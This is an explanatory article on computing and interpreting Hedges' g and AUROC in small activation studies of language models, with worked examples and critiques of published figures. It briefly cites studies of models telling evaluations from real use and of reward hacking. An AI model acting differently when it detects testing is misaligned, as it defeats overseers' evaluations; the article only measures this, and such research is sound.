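# Hedges' g and AUROC in small interpretability studies of language models: how to report them and how to judge whether an effect is robust

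## What do Hedges' g and AUROC summarise in a study of prompt conditions?

Hedges' g and AUROC measure how far apart two groups of numbers are. Hedges' g is the difference between the two averages, in units of the spread within the groups. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random member of one group has a higher number than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. Both are used in interpretability research, which tries to explain the behaviour of language models from the numbers they compute internally. A common study design gives a model two sets of prompts, takes one measurement inside the model for each prompt and compares the sets. Each set often has only five to thirty prompts, and with so few, a large g or AUROC can arise for several reasons that have little to do with the property being studied.

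### From prompts to scores

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether a model's internal numbers differ between a test and an ordinary conversation. They began with sixteen pairs of short prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt states that the model is talking to a real user, and the other states that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Each of the two resulting sets is a prompt condition, which is a set of prompts that share a property under study and are compared with a set that lacks it.

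Next they ran the models. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The Gemma model in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per activation, so a single token yields about 339,000 numbers, including the input to the first layer. The smaller model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

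The researcher has to choose which token positions to read. Heidari and colleagues used the last token, a usual choice because each position in these models draws only on earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. The common alternative is to average over all tokens. The choice can change the result. In Nemotron3-49B, one of their six models, the last-token reading stayed around chance beyond the earliest layers, while the average over tokens separated the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers.

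Each prompt's activation contains several thousand numbers, which must be reduced to a single score before the prompt conditions can be compared. Heidari and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the evaluator prompts from that of the real-user prompts, which gives a direction in activation space. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activation lies along that direction.

A score can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell, for example, positive from negative sentences and turned the estimated probability of "positive" into a score. Researchers use the term loosely, and Heidari and colleagues also call their direction a probe. Other studies use the strength of a feature in a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns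 to rebuild activations from a large set of components, only some of which are active for any one token. Each component is a feature, and researchers try to match it to a recognisable concept. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a model whose activations hold 3,584 numbers.

For the comparison itself, Heidari and colleagues scored 100 real user messages and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark instead of the sixteen pairs, and computed AUROC at every layer. At the best layer, AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it fell below 0.5, meaning the scores ordered the prompts the wrong way round.

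### What the two figures do with sixteen scores

In an invented study with eight prompts per condition, the prompts in condition A score 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and those in condition B score 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8.

Condition A averages 7 and condition B 5.5, a gap of 1.5 points. Whether that gap is large depends on how much scores vary between prompts in the same condition. The pooled standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a score from its own condition's average, is also about 1.5. Cohen's d is the gap divided by this standard deviation, or about 1. Hedges' g is d with a small downward correction, because d tends to be too high in small samples, and here it is 0.97.

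AUROC is the proportion of pairs, each with one A prompt and one B prompt, in which the A prompt has the higher score, with ties counting half. Pairing every A prompt with every B prompt gives 64 pairs. The A prompt scores higher in 44 of them, the B prompt scores higher in 10, and 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (44 + 5)/64 = 0.77. A value of 0.5 means that the scores do not help to tell the conditions apart, and 1 means that every A score exceeds every B score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas g also depends on the distances between them.

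Eight other prompts per condition would have given somewhat different figures. Sampling error is the difference between a figure from one sample and the figure for the whole population of such prompts. Two standard tools for dealing with it are the p-value and the confidence interval. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, that is, if the conditions do not differ in that population. For the invented scores, a standard t test gives p = 0.06. A confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For the gap of 1.5 points, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 3.07. The sixteen scores are therefore compatible with no difference and with one twice as large as the observed gap.

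Effect sizes such as Hedges' g and AUROC measure how large the difference between conditions is. A p-value is used to judge whether the difference could be due to chance, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows, even if the size of the difference stays the same. Aoki and colleagues ran about 250 fixed sentences from each of three datasets and found statistically significant effects in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

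### Why the sets are small

Computing time is rarely the reason these studies are small. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), extracting activations for 150 prompts from three models took less than four hours on a single consumer graphics card.

Distinct prompts that match in everything except the property under study are scarce, because someone has to write them and check that the conditions do not also differ in length, topic or tone. For the clinical cases of Basu and colleagues, one physician wrote 200 patient descriptions, and three physicians independently labelled each of them and settled their disagreements. Few interpretability projects have that much labour available, so researchers reuse existing sets, as Heidari and colleagues did, or use a couple of dozen items. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of what models' numerical self-reports measure,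 builds each of its probes from 20 to 24 neutral questions, which the model answers under two opposing system prompts.

Running the same prompt again adds little evidence about how the model responds to other prompts. For a fixed text, the model returns the same activation each time, apart from rounding. If the model writes a reply and picks its words partly at random, repeated runs differ, but they still show only how it responds to that one prompt. *study 2 registration exploring representational counterparts*, a public plan for an activation study, specifies ten conversations for each of 60 items and uses the item as the unit of analysis throughout.

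A large number of prompts or generations can therefore come from a smaller number of independent units. *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b* reports 5,050 generations, but they come from 50 concepts and 50 sentences. The largest prompt set in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) has 224 prompts that vary the wording while holding the meaning fixed, so it contains fewer than 224 different questions. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) includes a replication with 24 prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates, and counts each template as one unit.

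### Which statistics the papers report

Recent work on activations uses Cohen's d more often than Hedges' g as the standardised difference. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reports d, with a confidence interval, for the difference in projections between prompts that ask the model to imitate one label and prompts that ask it to imitate the opposite label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses it for changes in feature strength. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, reports a d of 4.27 for the difference between twenty prompts that ask a model to examine itself and twenty about other topics, such as how water freezes.

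Hedges' g is much harder to find. A non-exhaustive search of activation studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that report it by name. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) reports g with 95% intervals, but for chatbots' answers in simulated therapy sessions, not for their activations. The label is routine in education research. For example, *Measuring fidelity of implementation of named active learning methods in physics* (2025) uses g because some of the courses it compares are small. Readers can't tell from the letter alone whether a paper has applied the small-sample correction. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) names Hedges' g and prints its formula, including the correction, but uses the letter d. If a paper gives uncorrected d and the number of prompts, readers can apply the correction themselves. It reduces d by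 about 5% with eight prompts per condition and about 2% with twenty.

Researchers often report AUROC when they treat the score as a detector. Some papers report it alongside a standardised difference such as d. Basu and colleagues compared 65 dangerous cases that a model had flagged with 79 that it had missed, and report a d of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.81 for the same direction. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports AUC, another abbreviation for AUROC, together with d′, a measure from the psychology of perception that also expresses separation in units of spread.

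Many studies report neither Hedges' g nor AUROC. *From Direction to Magnitude* (Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas, 2026) compares an identity-giving prompt with a generic prompt of the same length and with a short baseline. Its main result for one model is a separation of 0.034 (p = 0.002). The p-value is evidence against chance, but the separation is in units of the paper's own geometric measure, so readers can't compare it with a d or an AUROC from another paper. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) also relies on significance tests to identify the features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers.

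### Four meanings of "robust"

Readers who ask whether such an effect is robust may be asking whether the figure is precise, whether it holds up after accounting for the search that produced it, whether it measures what the researchers claim, or whether it recurs on new data. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Effect sizes and AUROCs are imprecise when samples are small. Dadfar first tried five prompts per condition and obtained a d of 8.87. With twenty per condition, d was 4.27 (confidence interval 3.08 to 6.51). Dadfar attributes the first figure to small-sample inflation, but the correction in Hedges' g would have lowered it only to about 8.0, so most of the drop must come from sampling error or from a difference between the two sets of prompts. Small samples also make null results hard to interpret. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), one model's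 reports on whether researchers had altered its activations gave an AUROC of exactly 0.500 over 24 pairs. According to the paper, 20 to 24 pairs per model are too few to distinguish a missing ability from an insensitive test.

Reporting the largest effect found across many parts of a model tends to overstate the effect. For each probe, *Don't Ask* selects the layer with the largest Cohen's d from a window of candidates, usually the middle 60% of layers. Basu and colleagues also searched 28 layers for the largest d, on a different measure, and found values from 0.28 at the input end to 1.39 at layer 22. Both papers state how they chose the layer, and readers need this information to account for the other 27 layers when interpreting the 1.39.

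An effect size can be precise and fairly selected yet still reflect something other than the property in the paper's title. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* took features that were more active on reasoning texts and inserted three tokens associated with each feature into 64-token passages that contained no reasoning. With the most effective insertion method, these few tokens produced an apparent reasoning effect, with an average d above 0.5 in all 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset tested and above 1.0 in six of them. Aoki and colleagues raise a related objection to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, arguing that a model asked to imitate morally good sentences can shift its activations simply by writing about kindness, without any special control over its internal state. An AUROC of 0.5 is also not always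 the right baseline. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), randomly drawn directions separated the prompt sets with an average AUROC of about 0.60. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the probe beat the best predictor based on the prompt alone by at most about three percentage points when predicting whether a model would answer correctly.

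Testing whether an effect recurs requires prompts that were not used to find it, and the result depends on how much they differ from the original ones. *The Value Axis* (2026) tested a direction meant to indicate whether a model is on the right track in a task, and its AUROC stayed above 0.95 on 25 held-out success criteria. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.947 on validation data of the same kind. On real and fabricated citations, the probe's AUROC was 0.434, and no other layer scored above 0.528.

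## How is Hedges' g calculated, and when does it mislead?

To calculate Hedges' g, researchers divide the difference between two group means by a standard deviation, then apply a small correction. The correction gives g its name but rarely changes its value much. Misleading values mostly come from the division, because researchers can choose among several standard deviations, and some of them can be very small, which makes g large.

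### The formulas

Suppose two conditions have n₁ and n₂ prompts, means x̄₁ and x̄₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The pooled standard deviation S and Cohen's d are:

S = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / S

In the invented study with eight prompts per condition, the means are 7.0 and 5.5, a difference of 1.5. The squared distances of the A scores from their mean add up to 12, and those of the B scores to 18. Dividing the total of 30 by 14 gives 2.14, whose square root is 1.464. So d is 1.5/1.464, or 1.02.

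The 14 is the number of degrees of freedom, m = n₁ + n₂ − 2, which is the sixteen scores less the two means estimated from them. The correction depends on nothing else. The statistician Larry Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, derived its exact form using the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions:

c(m) = Γ(m/2) / [√(m/2) × Γ((m − 1)/2)]

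g = c(m) × d

For m = 14 the factor is 0.945, so g is 0.97. Most people use the approximation 1 − 3/(4m − 1), which here is 1 − 3/55, also 0.945. Its largest error is 0.007, at m = 2, and at m = 10 it is accurate to within 0.00033. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* uses 1 − 3/(4N − 9), which is the same formula written in terms of the total sample size N.

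### Why d is too high on average

The standard deviation of a small sample can be too low or too high, and dividing by one that is too low raises d more than dividing by one that is equally too high lowers it. If the true gap and the true standard deviation are both 1, the true effect is 1. Sample standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2 would give effects of 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04. Hedges showed that, for normally distributed scores with the same true spread in both conditions, the average value of d is the true effect divided by c(m). Multiplying d by c(m) therefore removes the bias for any effect size.

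Averaging many small studies does not remove this bias, because every study shares it. With more studies, the average converges on the wrong value. In Hedges' example, with five subjects per group and a standard deviation taken from only one group, the overestimate is about 25%.

With the pooled standard deviation, the bias is smaller:

| Prompts per condition | m | Correction c(m) | Average excess of d | Standard deviation of g across repeated studies, if the true effect is 1 |
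|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.903 | 10.8% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.958 | 4.4% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.980 | 2.0% | 0.34 |
| 50 | 98 | 0.992 | 0.8% | 0.21 |

The last column is calculated from the variance formula in the same paper. With five prompts per condition, the correction removes a bias of about 0.1 from an estimate that is typically off by 0.7. This makes g correct on average over many studies but does little to improve the estimate from any single study, so a confidence interval is needed to show that study's uncertainty.

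The ambiguity of the letter g goes back to the 1981 paper, which uses plain g for the uncorrected figure and adds a superscript U for the corrected one. UCCS's *Effect Size (ES)*, a university reference page, uses g in nearly the same way. Its "Hedges's g" divides by the pooled standard deviation defined above, with no small-sample factor, and its "Cohen's d" divides by a slightly smaller standard deviation, with N in the denominator instead of N − 2. By that convention, the invented study has a g of 1.02 and a d of 1.10. The choice of standardiser can cause much larger discrepancies than these.

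### Which standard deviation goes underneath

The gap of 1.5 points stays the same in every row below.

| Standardiser | Value | Gap divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled within-condition SD | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| SD of condition B only | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| SD of condition A only | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| SD of all sixteen scores | 1.61 | 0.93 |
| SD of paired differences, prompts paired in the order listed | 0.53 | 2.81 |
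| SD of paired differences, one list reversed | 2.88 | 0.52 |

Gene Glass proposed dividing by the control group's standard deviation, and Hedges set out to analyse the resulting estimator, Glass's delta. Glass was considering experiments that compare several treatments with one control, where pooling the two groups in each comparison could give different effect sizes for identical mean differences. Hedges replied that this argument does not apply when there are only two groups with equal true variances, and that pooling then gives a more precise standard deviation. Glass's version also needs a stronger correction because it uses only the control group's n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a correction factor of 0.888 for eight control prompts.

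Prompt conditions often have no natural control. Either the real-user or the evaluator prompts of Heidari and colleagues could serve as the control, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the scores can choose whichever gives the larger effect size. If the two standard deviations differ a lot, that difference is a finding, and the paper should report both standard deviations.

The standard deviation of all the scores together includes the gap between the conditions, so it grows with the effect. With equal numbers of prompts in each condition, dividing the mean difference by this total standard deviation always gives a d below 2, however well the conditions separate. A d of 4 calculated with the pooled standard deviation becomes about 1.8, so a published d that uses the total standard deviation needs converting before it is compared with pooled values.

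The pooled standard deviation depends on how the researcher measured each prompt. Hedges showed that measurement error adds to the spread within groups and so lowers the standardised difference. Scores from randomly sampled replies contain this error, while scores from fixed texts contain almost none. If random sampling accounts for half of the variance between prompts when each is scored on a single reply, the expected d is 71% of its error-free value with one reply per prompt and 95% with the average of ten. Two laboratories using the same prompts and model could therefore report different effect sizes only because one averaged more replies.

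### Paired prompts

Many studies use pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in the property of interest. Researchers can then take the difference within each pair and divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The result is usually written d_z.

Suppose the sixteen invented scores came from eight such pairs:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
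| A prompt | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| B prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The average difference is still 1.5, but the standard deviation of the differences is only 0.53, so d_z is 2.81, nearly three times d. The p-value drops from 0.06 to 0.0001. Pairing the lowest A score with the highest B score, the next lowest with the next highest, and so on would give a d_z of only 0.52.

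Pairing matters because the variance of the differences is s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂, where r is the correlation between the two members of a pair. If the two standard deviations are equal, d_z is d divided by √(2(1 − r)). It equals d at r = 0.5, but is 2.2 times d at r = 0.9 and seven times d at r = 0.99. Minimal pairs, which differ in a word or two, can easily have correlations that high, since most of an activation reflects what the two prompts have in common.

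A paired effect size can be smaller than the ordinary one. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compares two versions of a model on 60 matched encounters and reports a d_z of 0.77, while the ordinary d on the same data is 0.97. Different evaluators graded the two transcripts in each pair, and their disagreements added to the spread of the differences. If the standard deviations are equal, the ratio of d_z to d implies a correlation of about 0.2 between the paired scores. The paper warns that the two effect sizes are not interchangeable.

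Both are valid, but they measure different things. A large d_z means that adding the property shifts the score by a similar amount whatever the topic, while a large d means that the two sets of scores lie far apart. The latter matters when someone sees a single prompt and wants to know which condition it belongs to. In the invented pairs, all eight differences are positive, but an A prompt about one topic often scores below a B prompt about another.

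A paired study can use a paired test and still report the ordinary d. Aoki and colleagues did this when they tested whether models can shift a probe's output while repeating a fixed sentence. They used a paired t test to compare the same sentences under two kinds of feedback, and calculated d by dividing the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation. Their effects could be significant, with p < 0.001 in many settings, even though every d stayed below 0.5, because the paired test could detect a consistent shift that was small compared with the differences between sentences. If they had reported only d_z, readers could not have seen how small the shift was.

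Other papers use a label that doesn't show which standard deviation they divided by. *Adaptive Dual Residual U-Net with Attention Gate and Multiscale Spatial Attention Mechanisms* (2026), a medical-imaging paper, divides by the standard deviation of the differences but calls the result "Cohen's d", so readers can tell only from the printed formula.

The small-sample correction for d_z uses m = n − 1, where n is the number of pairs, so the approximation becomes 1 − 3/(4n − 5). *Standardized Descriptive Index for Measuring Deviation and Uncertainty in Psychometric Indicators* (2025) gives this form for a single sample, and it applies here because the paired differences form a single sample. For eight pairs the factor is 0.89, which reduces a d_z of 2.81 to 2.49. Using the factor for two independent groups of eight would correct by only half as much.

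### Scores that barely vary

As the spread within conditions approaches zero, g grows without limit. If the invented gap of 1.5 points came from prompts so alike that their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, d would be 15. Prompts made by filling in one template with different names can easily be this similar. The gap would still be 1.5 points, so the larger d would not necessarily mean that the model responds more strongly to the difference between conditions.

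*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) addresses a mild case of this. It compares models' answers to a personality questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average standard deviation within each sex ranges from 0.189 to 0.397, depending on model and language. A raw gap of 0.2 points would give a d of about 1.06 with the smallest standard deviation and 0.50 with the largest. The paper reports the standard deviations and shows that its ranking of three models also holds for the raw difference, so unequal spread alone cannot explain the ranking.

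The divisor can also be small because it measures something other than the spread of individual items. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested how well models classify 200 news articles with and without worked examples in the prompt. For one model, two examples raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.525 to 0.866, and they report a d of 10.98. They attribute this effect size to near-zero variance without examples, where they say the model fails very consistently.

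The reported d of 10.98 appears to come from dividing by a standard error instead of a standard deviation. The gap was 0.341, so the divisor must have been about 0.031. If a model gets about half the articles right, its scores are 0 and 1 in roughly equal numbers, and their standard deviation is about 0.5, the largest possible. A value near 0.03 is typical of the standard error, which describes how much the average over 200 articles would vary between samples, and it is close to what the paper's own confidence intervals imply. If so, the reported d is too large by a factor of about √200, or 14. Treating F1 roughly as the share of correct answers gives a d of about 0.8.

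Readers can often catch such errors by checking d against the p-value. For two independent conditions, the t statistic is d × √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)), so d, the sample sizes and p must be consistent. In the invented study, t is 1.02 × 2, or about 2.05, which matches p = 0.06. For another model, Dwivedi and Soni report a d of 1.70 with p = 0.23. With 200 articles per condition, that d would give a t of 17 and a p-value near zero.

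### Attention heads with nearly parallel means

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, found a large d that he came to regard as an artefact. He was looking for attention heads (the components of a layer that move information between token positions) that behave differently when a small model answers correctly than when it answers wrongly. For each head, he used the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers as a direction, as Heidari and colleagues did, and computed d from the samples' projections onto it.

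In one model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the top heads reached a d above 1.3, but the two group means pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine between 0.96 and 0.998 on every top head (1 means parallel, 0 means perpendicular). Sadasivan concluded that d was inflated because the small difference between the means lay along a direction in which individual samples hardly vary, and that a linear boundary could not separate the groups.

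The difference between two group means can be small next to the activations themselves, and d does not show this. But a cosine near 1 between the means does not imply that the groups are hard to separate. Suppose the means are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. If each group has a standard deviation of 1.5 along the second coordinate, the means are 1.33 standard deviations apart on that coordinate, so d is 1.33. The shared value of 10 brings the cosine close to 1 but does not affect d.

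A more serious problem is that he computed the direction and the d from the same samples. With many coordinates, the means of two random groups always differ somewhere, and projecting onto that difference makes the groups look separated even when they differ only by chance. For a head with p independent coordinates of equal variance and n samples per group, random labels give a d of around √(2p/n), which is 1.6 for 64 coordinates and 50 samples per group. Real coordinates are correlated, which lowers the figure, but a d of 1.3 from this procedure is weak evidence until it recurs on samples that weren't used to choose the direction.

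### Cohen's labels

Papers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen's textbook on statistical power in the behavioural sciences. Researchers planning a study need to guess the effect size to decide how many participants to recruit, and Cohen offered the three values as rough conventions for those who had no better estimate. He illustrated a large effect with, among other examples, the difference in height between 13-year-old and 18-year-old girls.

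Cohen's conventions for small, medium and large effects assume the kind of variation found among people. Nobody has established what effects are typical for activations, and the researcher largely determines how much the prompts vary. Prompts made from a template usually produce a smaller standard deviation than messages collected from real users, so the same difference in means gives a larger d. With templated prompts, d can therefore be large on Cohen's scale even when the model has done nothing remarkable.

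Selection makes the labels even less informative, because the 100 largest values out of thousands will look impressive on any fixed scale. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* ranks thousands of features by d and averages the top 100 in each setting. The averages run from 0.675 to 1.043, which the paper describes as medium to large by standard conventions.

Researchers have also applied the labels to quantities Cohen did not define them for. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in language models, applies the thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to d_z and counts 28 of 36 comparisons between models as large. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) applies similar thresholds to a shift expressed as a fraction of the range of a five-point scale. On that measure,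 a "large" effect must move the average answer by 3.2 points out of a possible 4.

In another analysis, Fitz and colleagues compare benchmark scores of models told to be highly conscientious with those of models told to be the opposite. The means are 0.846 and 0.700 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.082, so d is 1.78. They compare this with 0.8, which counts as large in behavioural science. The standard deviation is the spread of whole benchmark scores across rewordings and repeated runs. Each score averages many questions, so it varies much less than single answers do. If the units were individual questions, marked right or wrong, the same means would give a d of about 0.35. The drop of almost 15 percentage points is easy to understand without either value of d.

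People who extend the scale upwards disagree about the labels. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) starts "very large" at 1.5, while Dwivedi and Soni start it at 1.2, so a d of 1.3 is "large" on the first scale and "very large" on the second. It is more useful to compare an effect with others measured on the same model in the same way, such as the d between two sets of prompts that differ only in wording.

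### What a paper has to print

In the first of their two analyses, Fitz and colleagues could not compute Cohen's d, Hedges' g or Glass's delta, because their data contained only the mean for each condition, with no individual scores or within-condition variances. Readers of many papers are in the same position. To let them recompute g, a paper has to print:

- the number of independent prompts in each condition;
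- the mean and the standard deviation of the scores in each condition, in the original units;
- the formula for the standardiser, and whether g includes the small-sample correction;
- for paired prompts, also the standard deviation of the differences or the correlation within pairs.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) gives the formulas for d and the pooled standard deviation in two lines, which answers most of the questions above. Papers also need to report standard deviations with enough digits for readers to check d. If a paper gives a gap of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the unrounded standard deviation could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, and d anything from 2 to 6. Error bars need to be labeled as standard deviations or standard errors, because with twenty prompts a standard deviation is about 4.5 times as large as a standard error.

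If the means or standard deviations are missing, a test statistic can sometimes replace them. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* converted t and F values for such studies. For independent conditions, d is t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). This formula fails badly if the t value came from a paired test. In the invented pairs, t is 7.94, so the formula gives a d of 3.97, but the ordinary d is 1.02 and d_z is 2.81.

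Researchers running small studies can avoid these problems by publishing the individual scores. Forty numbers fit in a short table, and readers can use them to compute g with any standardiser and check whether one or two unusual prompts produced the effect.

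## What does AUROC measure, and how does it relate to Hedges' g?

AUROC measures how well a score reveals which condition a prompt came from. *Comparing experimental conditions using modern statistics* traces this approach to communication theory, where a receiver infers the source of an observed value. Hedges' g instead starts from known conditions and compares their average scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a short formula converts one measure to the other. Real scores often don't fit this formula, and papers also use the name AUROC for results that deserve different amounts of trust.

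### Moving a threshold over the scores

The simplest way to guess a prompt's condition is to choose a threshold and call every prompt that reaches it an A prompt. In the invented study with eight prompts per condition, lowering the threshold one point at a time has these results:

| Threshold | A prompts called A | B prompts called A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
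| 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |

The share of A prompts called A is the true-positive rate, and the share of B prompts called A is the false-positive rate. If researchers know how harmful each kind of error is, they can pick the threshold that minimizes total harm. Otherwise, they can plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. This plot is the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it.

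Straight lines join the points, so the area under the curve divides into trapezoids. With both axes measured in prompts instead of rates, the trapezoids' areas from left to right are 2, 4, 12, 15, 8 and 8, which add up to 49. The whole square has an area of 8 × 8 = 64, so AUROC is 49/64, or 0.766.

Counting pairs, with half a point for each tie, also gave 49. The two methods agree because each step to the right on the curve adds one B prompt, and the height of the curve there is the number of A prompts that outscore it. Where A and B prompts tie, the line slopes, and the area of the triangle beneath it adds half a point for each tied pair.

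The Mann–Whitney test, or Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses the same count. It ranks all sixteen scores from lowest to highest, giving tied scores their average rank. The A ranks add up to 85. Subtracting 36, the smallest possible total for eight ranks, leaves the test statistic U = 49. AUROC is therefore U/(n₁n₂), an equivalence that Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982, according to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*. For the invented scores, the test gives a p-value of about 0.08, close to the 0.06 from the t test.

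This is not a test of medians, although some guides describe it as one, including pROC's *Frequently asked questions*, the help page of a widely used ROC package for R. The scores 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 and 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 both have a median of 5, but their AUROC is 0.82.

AUROC does not use any pairing of prompts. It is still 0.77 for the eight matched pairs because it also includes the 56 comparisons between prompts on different topics.

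If the score is just yes or no, the ROC curve has a single corner, and the area under it is (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate)/2.

### Converting between d and AUROC

Suppose that the scores in both conditions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and that the means differ by d × σ. Draw one score from each condition and subtract the B score from the A score. This difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is dσ, and its standard deviation is √2 × σ, because the variances of independent scores add. The A score is the higher one whenever the difference is above zero, which has the probability

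AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In the invented study, d/√2 is 0.725 and Φ(0.725) is 0.766, the same as the direct count. Sixteen real scores would seldom agree so well.

| d | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 2% |

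*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* gives 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 as thresholds for small, medium and large values of this probability. These correspond to Cohen's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the table, so they are not an independent reason to call an effect on activations large.

The reverse formula is d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, tabulates it for 500 values of AUROC and treats unequal variances separately. If the score was fixed in advance, AUROC doesn't need a small-sample correction like the one in Hedges' g, because the average AUROC over many small studies equals the population value.

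When a paper reports both figures, the formula can be used to check the shape of the score distributions. Basu and colleagues report a d of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.814 for one direction. Under the formula, a d of 0.97 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.754, and an AUROC of 0.814 corresponds to a d of 1.26. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since both figures were calculated from the same cases. A few extreme scores could have inflated the standard deviation and so lowered d, or the paper may have used a different standardiser. A plot of the scores would show which explanation is correct.

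### Where the two figures part

In the invented study, changing the highest A score from 9 to 29 leaves AUROC at 0.766, because the order of the scores stays the same. The gap between the means grows from 1.5 to 4, but d falls from 1.02 to 0.70, because the outlier increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the gap. Taking logarithms of the scores would also change d but not AUROC.

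Unequal spread matters most when the conditions also have different numbers of prompts. If the A scores are normal with a standard deviation of 3, the B scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the means differ by 2, AUROC is 0.74 however many prompts each condition has. But the pooled standard deviation gives more weight to the larger condition, so d is about 0.70 with 90 A prompts and 10 B prompts, and about 1.52 with 10 A prompts and 90 B prompts.

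AUROC and Hedges' g can both mislead when scores have two peaks. Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature is strongly active on half of the A prompts and silent on all the others, A and B alike. Each active prompt scores higher than every B prompt, and each silent A prompt ties with them, so AUROC is 0.75 however strong the activity. In a large sample, d is 1.41, which the formula would convert to an AUROC of 0.84. If the feature is active on only a fifth of the A prompts, AUROC is 0.6, which looks poor even though every prompt that activates the feature is an A prompt. The ROC curve shows this, because it rises straight up to a true positive rate of 0.2 before any false positives appear. Genetics has a similar problem with genes that differ only in some samples, and *Arrow plot* presents a graphical tool for finding them.

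Two groups of scores can also differ even when d is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. This happens if one group scores 1, 2, 8 and 9 and the other scores 4, 5, 5 and 6. Both groups have a mean of 5, but every score in the first is at least three points from the mean, while every score in the second is within one point of it.

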